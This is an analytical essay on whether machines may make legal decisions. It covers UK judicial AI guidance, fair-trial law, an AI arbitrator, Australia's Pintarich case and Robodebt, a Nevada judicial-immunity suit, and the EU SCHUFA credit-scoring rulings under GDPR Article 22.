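The largest possible saving is 59 minutes a case, and about two-thirds of it comes from not checking properly. Vos is right that checking takes a lot of time, and anyone who has promised large savings will want judges to move down the table. But careful checking may be worth more than he allows. Most of the two-year wait in his damages example is time in a queue. If a court receives 40 claims a week and decides 30, its queue grows by 10 a week. Cutting the judge's time per case by a third would let the court decide 45 a week, so the queue would shrink by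 5 a week. This could end the backlog with humans still deciding every case.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that automation bias grows as a system becomes more reliable, until the person in the loop is only a rubber stamp, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*. He also fears that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose the ability to tell when the system's answer is wrong. The 40-minute judge in the table might gradually become unable to do more than the 10-minute judge, even with the extra time.

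Lord Sales might nevertheless accept some automatic determination of low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree. He expects people who use AI to write their claims to bring a huge number of cases, and thinks the courts may need AI to cope. This is consistent with the rest of his position, because an openly automatic decision in a small case doesn't mislead anyone into thinking a judge considered it, and it leaves judges more time to maintain their skills on other cases.

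### What judges may use now

Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October. It calls its approach "cautious but positive". AI is to support judicial decision-making, not replace it. The central restriction, as Legal Cheek quotes it, is that AI tools may not decide who wins or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that AI must not displace the assessment of evidence.

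Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that the courts have piloted AI for summarising and transcribing material, redacting documents, building chronologies, analysing documents and rewriting text in accessible language. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. A judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. The pilots also tested how much checking the outputs needed, and Vos's objection depends on that amount.

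Of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, the statement lets machines help with acquiring and analysing information, and keeps the selection of an outcome for the judge. This division is less clear in practice, because a chronology of the rent dispute that left out the tenant's November call could settle the case before the judge began to reason about it, even if she then did all the reasoning herself. Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior judge, described this danger in a lecture that The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* reports. She fears a drift from standardised prompts to standardised summaries, then to standardised risk scores, and finally to standardised outcomes, and does not expect "a dramatic coup by machine".

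AI can hardly displace a judge's reasoning if she uses it only after she has decided. Rozenberg, in *Judging AI*, quotes Birss as saying that he gives a judgment to a secure copy of Microsoft's Copilot only after he has finished writing it, and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with what it finds. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports a similar sequence for anonymised judgments, in which the judge writes the judgment in the normal way and the AI then suggests changes. Even in 2023, when Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment, he gave it a task whose answer he already knew. Summaries and chronologies are produced before the judge has started reasoning, so they need closer checking than such clerical work might seem to need.

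Lady Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told peers that the courts were talking about "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). By that distinction, deciding which facts go into the summary of a disputed case is probably work for the judge.

The statement is guidance for the senior judiciary, the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, and the judiciary will keep it under review as the technology changes. It isn't meant to limit what Parliament may enact. If Parliament created a track in which machines decided small claims with the parties' consent, as Vos envisages, judges would have to revise the statement or treat the new track as something other than judicial work.

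### Lord Sumption's objection

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, would rule out such a track permanently. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article he wrote in June 2026 for *The Daily Telegraph*. He welcomes AI for managing large volumes of material, for instance in complex fraud cases, but says it lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people and "their failings and their follies". He says judges' work "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic", because impressions and moral and emotional responses also matter. He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept losing a case if the decision seems to come from a machine.

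The point about empathy is stronger in some cases than in others. A judge who sentences a frightened nineteen-year-old, or decides how long a tenant should have to pay, has to imagine what the order will do to that person. A judge who values a broken wrist by comparing it with other broken wrists needs much less empathy. Emotional responses also have a mixed record. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy seems to have swayed the federal judges more than precedent did. Sumption could say that good judges know which of their responses to trust, but he would need evidence that most judges do.

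Vos now disagrees with Sumption about whether people will accept machine decisions. This is an empirical question, but neither judge cites any measurements. Vos thinks younger people see no need for "ageing humans" in dusty courtrooms to deliver justice, and don't share older lawyers' hostility to the idea of a cheaper and quicker machine.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in which ordinary people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human judge or an AI judge. They varied whether the party got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. People rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a more interpretable decision, and in some circumstances people saw the AI proceedings as no less fair than human ones.

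The human advantage seemed to come mainly from beliefs about accuracy and about how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. Doubts about whether the AI had understood the litigant's perspective, or had let her speak, mattered less. If Sumption's account of public attitudes were right, we would expect doubts about understanding to matter most. An advantage that comes from beliefs about accuracy should shrink if machines become more accurate and people find out. But the participants were judging stories about other people, and ChatGPT had not yet made most of them familiar with AI. Sumption's prediction was about people who lose, and someone who has just lost her home might feel differently about the machine that decided her case.

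### An "independent and impartial tribunal"

The law might not allow machine judges even if the public accepted them. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK, entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. It also requires the hearing to take place within a reasonable time, so a two-year wait can also be a problem under Article 6.

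Vos thinks a machine is probably not such a tribunal, though he can see both sides. He argues that its training dictates its responses, so it can only mimic independence, but he concedes that upbringing and education shape human judges too. In the end he relies instead on the claim that machines can't feel empathy or show mercy. It is not clear why this would make a tribunal less independent, since a judge may be entirely independent without feeling empathy, and empathy for one party may make her less impartial.

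The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, has used more practical tests. In *Campbell and Fell v United Kingdom* (1984), it assessed a body's independence from the executive and the parties by considering how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the body appears independent. These tests apply quite well to software. A court would want to know who trained the model, who can change it, and whether the government can replace it after a run of unwelcome rulings. In a claim against the Ministry of Justice, a model that the Ministry had bought and could reconfigure would be hard to see as independent, even if it were capable of mercy. Giving control of the model to an independent body could remove this objection.

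A better textual argument for human judges comes from *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), where the Court said that the notion of a tribunal implies judges selected on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. A model might be competent, but it would be odd to credit it with moral integrity. Still, the case concerned a minister's interference in human appointments, so the Court had no reason to consider machines. The requirement that a tribunal be "established by law" is easier to satisfy, since a legislature could pass a statute creating an automated one.

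In a 2025 report to the General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes the firmer view that a fair trial requires a human judge. Council of Europe draft guidelines on generative AI in courts similarly say that "effective access to a human judge is always guaranteed". Both carry some authority, but neither binds a court as a Strasbourg judgment would. The guidelines' wording would also allow a machine to decide first, provided the litigant could then reach a human judge. How much of the decision that judge could reconsider would again depend on the scope of the appeal.

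Vos raises the possibility that, if a machine can't be a tribunal, Article 6 is breached every time machine learning informs a judge's decision. That seems too strong, because expert witnesses and law clerks regularly inform judges' decisions and they aren't tribunals. It matters whether the judge still decides, and that would be hard to believe if the judge approved the machine's output in one minute.

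### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't govern English courts, although Vos worries that breaching its standards could discourage EU investment in the UK. Point 8(a) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Vos notes that the wording may cover only systems that advise judges, but thinks it would be surprising if it left out systems that make the decisions themselves.

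Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee and override them while they are in use, but it does not in itself require a person to make each decision. Recital 61 comes closer, stating that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that final decision-making must remain a "human-driven activity". But a recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty of its own. Recital 61 also excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category, so Birss's anonymisation tool would probably not count as high-risk.

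The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The limited right to a human decision in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already applies, with an exception for explicit consent.

### Delegation by consent: eBay and an AI arbitrator

Vos's proposal differs from simply replacing judges because it requires consent. He says people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after legislation that follows a careful debate. As evidence that they would want to, he cites eBay, which he says promises to resolve small disputes free of charge within 48 hours of referral and claims to resolve 60 million a year. He estimates that England and Wales produce some 15 million disputes of every size each year.

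A typical eBay dispute starts when a buyer reports that a parcel never came or that its contents were not as described. The seller has a few days to offer a refund or answer the complaint. If they can't agree, one of them asks eBay to step in. eBay looks at the listing, the messages and the delivery records, and either refunds the buyer or closes the case. Many buyers and sellers settle before eBay steps in, so not all of the 60 million disputes end in a decision, let alone one made by a machine.

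The buyer also risks little by using the service, because she can still sue the seller if eBay refuses her a refund. On Vos's own account of what makes judging special, eBay's decision resembles the pension decision more than the court's, because the dispute can still go to court. People's satisfaction with eBay therefore shows that they will accept quick, rough decisions about small sums when they give up nothing important. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a machine as the final decision-maker.

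The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, offers a closer test. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone, without witnesses. The system learned from the reasoning in earlier construction awards. A case goes through these steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
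2. The system summarises the claims, and the parties check whether it has understood them.
3. It assesses each claim against the evidence and drafts an award with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if she thinks it necessary, and signs it.

Both sides can correct the summary before the system analyses the case, which is a sensible way to address the problem of the missing November call. Judges who use AI summaries could do the same. Restricting the system to documents also excludes the witnesses whose credibility would be hardest for a machine to judge.

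The human arbitrator formally decides the case, and the award binds the parties because she issues it. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale. But she starts with a complete draft that has an outcome and a justification, which is more than the English position statement would seem to allow a judge. Whether she makes a difference depends on how often she changes the result, and how long she spends on the draft before deciding to keep it. Arbitration also gives the parties very little chance of having the decision reviewed. In the United States, courts normally enforce an award even if the arbitrator made a mistake of law, so a contractor who accepts the AI arbitrator gives up far more than a disappointed buyer on eBay does.

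Construction companies are well placed to make this choice. They often have lawyers, know roughly what a dispute is worth, and can compare the cost of arbitrators. A tenant who finds an arbitration clause on page nine of her lease is less well placed, as perhaps is an injured person whom the court offers a machine's decision today or a judge's in two years. Vos predicts that acceptance of machine decisions will "rapidly become automatic". He may be right, but automatic acceptance is hard to reconcile with the informed consent he asks for. The state also controls how long people wait for a judge, so a government could get nearly everyone to consent by letting the wait grow, without persuading anyone that machines are good judges.

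The Strasbourg court considered a similar problem in *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018). Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, had to accept an arbitration clause to compete professionally. The Court held that people can waive the protection of a court by freely choosing arbitration. Pechstein's acceptance was not free, so the arbitration had to offer the guarantees of Article 6. By the same reasoning, a machine track would need a realistic alternative, which means human judges who can hear a rent claim in months.

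Both parties also have to agree, and one of them often gains from delay. An insurer may be in no hurry to pay for the broken wrist, and a tenant without money may prefer waiting for a judge to getting a quick decision from a machine. A court could let the claimant alone choose, but the defendant would then lose his human judge without having consented.

Some decisions also affect people other than those who would have to consent. Parents could agree to let a machine decide where their child lives, but the child may be too young to agree. A defendant might prefer to be sentenced by a machine, a choice Vos has asked his audiences to consider, but the victim and the public also have an interest in the sentence. And if landlords and tenants took all their boiler disputes to a private machine, no court would rule on whether the disrepair provision covers boilers. Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court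 judge, urged people to identify what the human elements contribute to the rule of law "before it is too late". Public rulings on new points are one such contribution, and the two parties to a dispute have little reason to pay for them.

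## Whether a computer's output is legally a decision: an Australian tax letter and a Nevada court order

Parliament could pass a statute making a machine's output binding in small claims. Often there is no such statute, and a court has to decide the output's legal effect after someone has relied on it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a taxpayer could hold the tax office to a letter that its computer had produced and its official had not read. Two of the three judges said he could not, because nobody had made the decision that the letter seemed to announce.

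### The letter of 8 December 2014

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart who had the authority to grant it, although he wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve anything above A$75,000.

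The two men spoke by telephone. According to Celantano's note, he asked for the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if the money arrived by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank.

Celantano typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. It offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out, and at trial he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last day. If the letter meant what it appeared to mean, the tax office had given up about A$318,000.

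The office then pursued Pintarich for the interest. In August 2015 it told him it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of what he owed. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again. Both sides accepted that he would win if the letter recorded a decision to cancel, so the court had to decide whether anyone had made one.

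Some facts weigh against Pintarich. The office sent him three more statements of account before he paid, and each showed a growing balance, so he had some warning that interest was still accruing.

### Whether someone has to think

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich about the natural reading of the letter. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, but he had not yet reached a conclusion about the interest, so that part of the letter did not express one.

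They took this two-part test from a refugee case, *Semunigus*, in which a tribunal member had signed his decision a few hours before a late submission arrived. The dispute was about whether he could still change his decision, and nobody doubted that he had made one. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, thought a test written to settle when a decision becomes final was a poor guide to whether there is a decision at all. He cited a case in which two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the local council had also refused the other, even if it never thought about the refusal.

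The majority replied that the polo case raised a different issue, and accepted that their test might not suit every context. The tax statute also gives their view some support, which they mentioned but did not rely on. It allowed the Commissioner to cancel this kind of interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances made it fair and reasonable, and it is hard to be satisfied of something without considering it.

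Kerr would have looked instead at whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would take the result to be a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the position would have been the same if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing the typist's mistake. He accepted some limits, such as that a dog catcher who issues a tax demand has not made a tax decision. But in his view, an authorised official who sends out what looks like a decision should not be able to disown it by describing what he was thinking at the time.

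Oddly, under the majority's test, the less an agency's officials think, the freer the agency is to go back on its letters. Suppose two officials send the same mistaken letter, one after reading the file, misjudging it and cancelling the interest, and the other after filling in a template and pressing a key. Only the first has made a decision, which the agency must accept unless it can find a legal defect in it. After the second letter, the agency can start again. The agency also has much better access to the evidence, since the taxpayer can't know what was in the official's mind. And as Kerr pointed out, the office still treated the payment arrangement in the same letter as its decision.

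The majority acknowledged that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such cases were "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, shares his doubt and regrets that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

Australians may still be able to rely on a computer-generated letter in some cases. At the appeal hearing, the judges raised a possible claim in contract or in estoppel, the doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Pintarich's lawyers then tried to add both claims, but the court refused because the tax office might have called different evidence if it had faced them at trial. Kerr thought the new claims had potential merit.

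In this case, the test that makes human thought essential to a decision protected the agency from the person it had misled, though someone who holds the reserved-core view might welcome such a test. The test could sometimes help a person who receives an automated demand for money, since she could argue that nobody decided she owed it. But it could also leave someone who receives an automated refusal with no decision for a court to review.

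### Treating the output as an official's decision

Legislatures can avoid this problem with a legal fiction. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's. Huggins reports that by 2017 a journalist had found 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that authorised computers to make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer.

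The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want a federal bill drafted, describes the usual arrangement. A system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express statutory authority. The statute also has to nominate someone, by position, who has ultimate responsibility, and it typically provides that the computer's decision is "taken to be made" by that person. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency. (The note requires a natural person, but then allows the agency itself where it is a separate legal entity.)

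With such a provision, nobody has to ask what an agency head thought about a claim she never saw. The claimant has a decision to challenge and knows whose it is.

Such a provision probably would not have helped Pintarich, though, because he would still have had to show that the computer had decided something. The tax office used the template to write letters and had not set it up to decide requests about interest.

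Statutes of this kind may let an official substitute a new decision for the computer's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies to consider whether the person affected could have the substituted decision reviewed. An agency with this power can still reverse what its computer told someone, but it must do so openly, within any limits Parliament has set, and without relying on the argument that no official had considered the matter.

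The guidance note separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. It doesn't rule out automating the second kind, but agencies must first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will also check whether a system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly where each case should be decided on its merits.

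iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", defined to include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". This would almost directly answer *Pintarich*, because the law would treat the computer as having the mental process that the judges could not find. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that people's most basic rights were at stake and that automated decisions would become harder to review. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) records that the government changed the bill in July and again in August. The clause is therefore better evidence of what ministers were willing to propose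 than of the final law.

### A Nevada judge's immunity

In the United States, the question of what counts as a decision arose when T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, tried to sue Mari Parlade, the judge hearing his divorce. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions in a single document, calling them frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "Memorandum of Points and Authorities". Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took the mistake as proof that AI had read his motions and that the judge had not.

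This is weak evidence. A simple text search might miss a heading because of its capitals, but a language model would normally recognise the heading with or without them, and a strict or hurried person might also insist on capitals. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, notes that no fact in the federal court's decision supports the allegation.

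Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from civil suits over their judicial acts, even when they act wrongly or maliciously. They lose that immunity if the act was not judicial or if they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who delegates an entire decision has not judged anything.

On 12 August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed Phillips's suit against Parlade. Her decision depended on the kind of act he was complaining about, so she did not need to find out how Parlade had reached her ruling. Issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside her chambers. He had also cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction. Volokh, writing in Reason, explains that under Navarro's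 decision Phillips could not sue Parlade in federal court even if Parlade had relied entirely on AI. Such a litigant could still appeal, apply for a writ or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

Under the Australian majority's test, a ruling that no judge had thought about might not be a decision. Navarro's approach is closer to Kerr's, because both looked at the official's role and the circumstances rather than at what the official was thinking. But the Australian judges had to determine whether an official had used a power, while Navarro had to determine whether a litigant could sue a judge personally.

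Thought should stay out of the test for immunity because immunity is meant to let judges decide without fear of being sued by whoever loses. It would not achieve this if the loser could get round it by alleging that the judge hadn't been thinking. Phillips illustrates the risk. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) describes his suit as at least the tenth he had brought in federal court over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful.

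Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, or whether the law or judicial ethics would allow a judge to delegate a ruling to it. Nor did she decide whether such a ruling should survive an appeal, or whether it would deny the parties the fair tribunal that Phillips said the Fourteenth Amendment guaranteed him. An appeal court could, without contradiction, hold that the judge was immune but that the ruling was invalid because no judge had made it. Another federal trial court would also be free to disagree with Navarro, perhaps in a case where the plaintiff had better evidence and had found supporting legal authority.

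### Germany's line between classes of decision

Germany has tried to settle in advance which official decisions a machine may make. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the leeway German law gives officials in applying certain evaluative terms, for instance when they mark an examination. An authority could fully automate a fee that depends only on a vehicle's weight, but not the decision about Pintarich's interest, because the tax statute gave the Commissioner discretion to cancel the interest whenever that was "otherwise appropriate".

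This is close to, but not the same as, the distinction between rules and standards. German courts treat many evaluative terms, such as "reliable" when applied to a trader, as having one correct application, and they review officials' use of these terms in full. Officials then have no margin of assessment, even though applying the term may take a good deal of judgement. Section 35a's only requirement for automating such decisions is that a law permits it.

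New Zealand's government made a similar distinction when Parliament passed a welfare bill in May 2026. It said automation would be used only where decisions "are straightforward and do not require discretion" (*Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026).

A line of this kind is attractive because an agency can apply it before building anything, without measuring how well the software performs. It also gives the reserved-core view a workable legal form, since people still weigh the reasons. But it offers much less protection if software can do serious harm while applying a simple rule.

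### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly gave totals for a year or for a period of employment. When those totals didn't match what a recipient had reported, the system sent them a request to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips that might be several years old, the system could calculate a debt as if they had earned the same amount in every fortnight the total covered.

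A simplified example shows how this goes wrong. A benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims the benefit. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| For each fortnight on benefits | Using her real earnings | Using the average |
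|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system gives her a debt of A$5,850. Averaging would have worked for someone with a steady wage, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work, which is often why they need to claim.

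The method can also miss real debts. Suppose a man claims the benefit all year and hides a single payment of A$2,600. He was not entitled to any benefit in that fortnight, so he owes A$550. But his income averages A$100 a fortnight, so the formula calculates no debt.

The software could do all of this arithmetic perfectly, and the calculation required no discretion, because a debt was the difference between what the law allowed and what the person received. A rule that reserved only discretionary decisions for humans would therefore have allowed Robodebt. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 even treated a computer's decision as the decision of the head of the department. That provision could establish who had decided that the woman owed A$5,850, but it could not supply the missing evidence of what she had earned. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by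 Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt.

When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Automation made this scale possible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that officials had previously carried out about 20,000 checks a year, and that the department expected about 783,000 in the first full year of the online system.

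In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would require a change in the law, but the proposal went to Cabinet without that warning. The Commission also criticised the scheme for requiring people to disprove debts from years earlier. Huggins recounts that in 2017 a Senate committee had already found a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage.

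The Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. It was right about how the scheme worked, but putting a person at the end of the process would not have been enough. An official told to average the income by hand would have reached the same A$5,850, more slowly. Officials could previously treat a mismatch as a reason to ask an employer for pay records. The scheme largely dropped that step, and people, not the software, had chosen to replace the fact the law required with one that was easier to obtain.

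German law has some protection against this besides section 35a. Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would miss. Welfare decisions come under a separate provision in the Social Code, which does not bar automating discretionary decisions but requires an official to handle any case that gives reason for individual attention. A duty to consider what people report would help a woman who still had her payslips, but it would do little for one who had moved house and never received the letter, unless the agency also had to prove the debt before demanding payment.

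### Reform after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government consulted on a framework until January 2025, but by early November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. It would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review.

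Telling people that a decision was automated is a modest requirement, but agencies often don't meet it. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* summarises an official review of the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed that they used automation to make decisions in the information they must publish about their work, and ten did not mention automation at all. Someone who doesn't know that a formula produced her debt is unlikely to ask whether it used her real earnings.

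A newer dispute reverses Robodebt's division of labour. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected the facts about older people who need care at home, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has turned those facts into a level of funding. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened were given less support, and that their assessors could not override the result. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has since passed a bill that would require the tool to support the assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house has yet to agree.

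## Credit scoring in Germany: when a score becomes the decision

When someone applies for a loan from a German bank, SCHUFA, a private credit agency, calculates how likely she is to repay and sends the bank a score. The bank then accepts or rejects her application, but SCHUFA may do most to cause a refusal, even if she never deals with it. SCHUFA argued that only its customers made decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled that calculating the score can itself be a decision, even though no person has thought about it. The majority in the Australian case *Pintarich*, by contrast, found no decision because no official had reached a conclusion.

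### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Cancelling a person's benefit has a legal effect because it changes what they are entitled to. Refusing them a loan usually doesn't, since nobody is entitled to one, but it can affect them just as seriously. A recital to the regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. An online shop's choice of which shoes to show a customer would normally be too trivial to count.

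Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition. The CJEU confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, that a company can infringe it even if the person affected never objects. Under its three exceptions, a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

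So the article starts close to the reserved-core view and ends close to the gradual view. If a machine's refusal were objectionable in itself, it would be hard to see why being necessary for a contract should make it acceptable. The exceptions make more sense if the main concern is leaving someone with no way to correct a mistake.

### The score and the refusal

A bank refused a loan to a woman, referred to in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA assigned people to groups with similar characteristics and predicted that they would behave as others in the group had. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to intervene,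 so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether scoring fell under Article 22. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret the article.

The Court applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, and the Court thought it broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
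2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Software had produced the score, so this condition was easily met.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank with too low a score, the bank refused in almost all cases.

The bank's employee matters only to the third condition. The Court relied on the finding that banks "draw strongly" on the score, and didn't examine how long the employee spent on the file or whether he understood it. A bank therefore can't turn the score into only advice by having a person pass on the refusal. The arrangement looks like level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer makes a suggestion, but it works more like level 7.

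The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so each company could send her to the other.

SCHUFA's duties depend partly on how banks use its scores. Suppose one bank rejects everyone below 70, while another asks applicants who score 62 for payslips and then lends to half of them. A score of 62, calculated in the same way, is a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank and perhaps only information when it goes to the second. The Court didn't specify how heavily a bank must rely on the score. Reliance in "almost all cases" is enough, but it is arguable whether a bank that departed from the score in one case out of five would meet the test.

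Still, the ruling describes who did what more accurately than SCHUFA did. SCHUFA determined where OQ ranked, the bank set the minimum rank it would accept, and the bank's employee may have contributed nothing. It seems reasonable to place duties on whoever shaped the outcome, even if that means treating more than one party as a decision-maker.

The judgment still allowed scoring, but "only under certain conditions", according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The contract exception was doubtful because the language versions of the GDPR differ. The law firm TLT points out that the English text covers a contract with "a data controller", which could include the bank, while the German text refers to "the controller", which suggests SCHUFA itself. German law had a provision on scoring,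 but it regulated the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that provision was sufficient.

### An explanation the applicant can use

A right to an explanation is of little use to OQ if the explanation is a page of formulas. The Court dealt with this problem in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman known as CK. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good.

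The Court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it can't simply refuse to disclose it, as SCHUFA had done. It has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

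For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her file had not shown an unpaid bill of 400 euros. If the bill belongs to someone with a similar name, she now knows which entry to contest.

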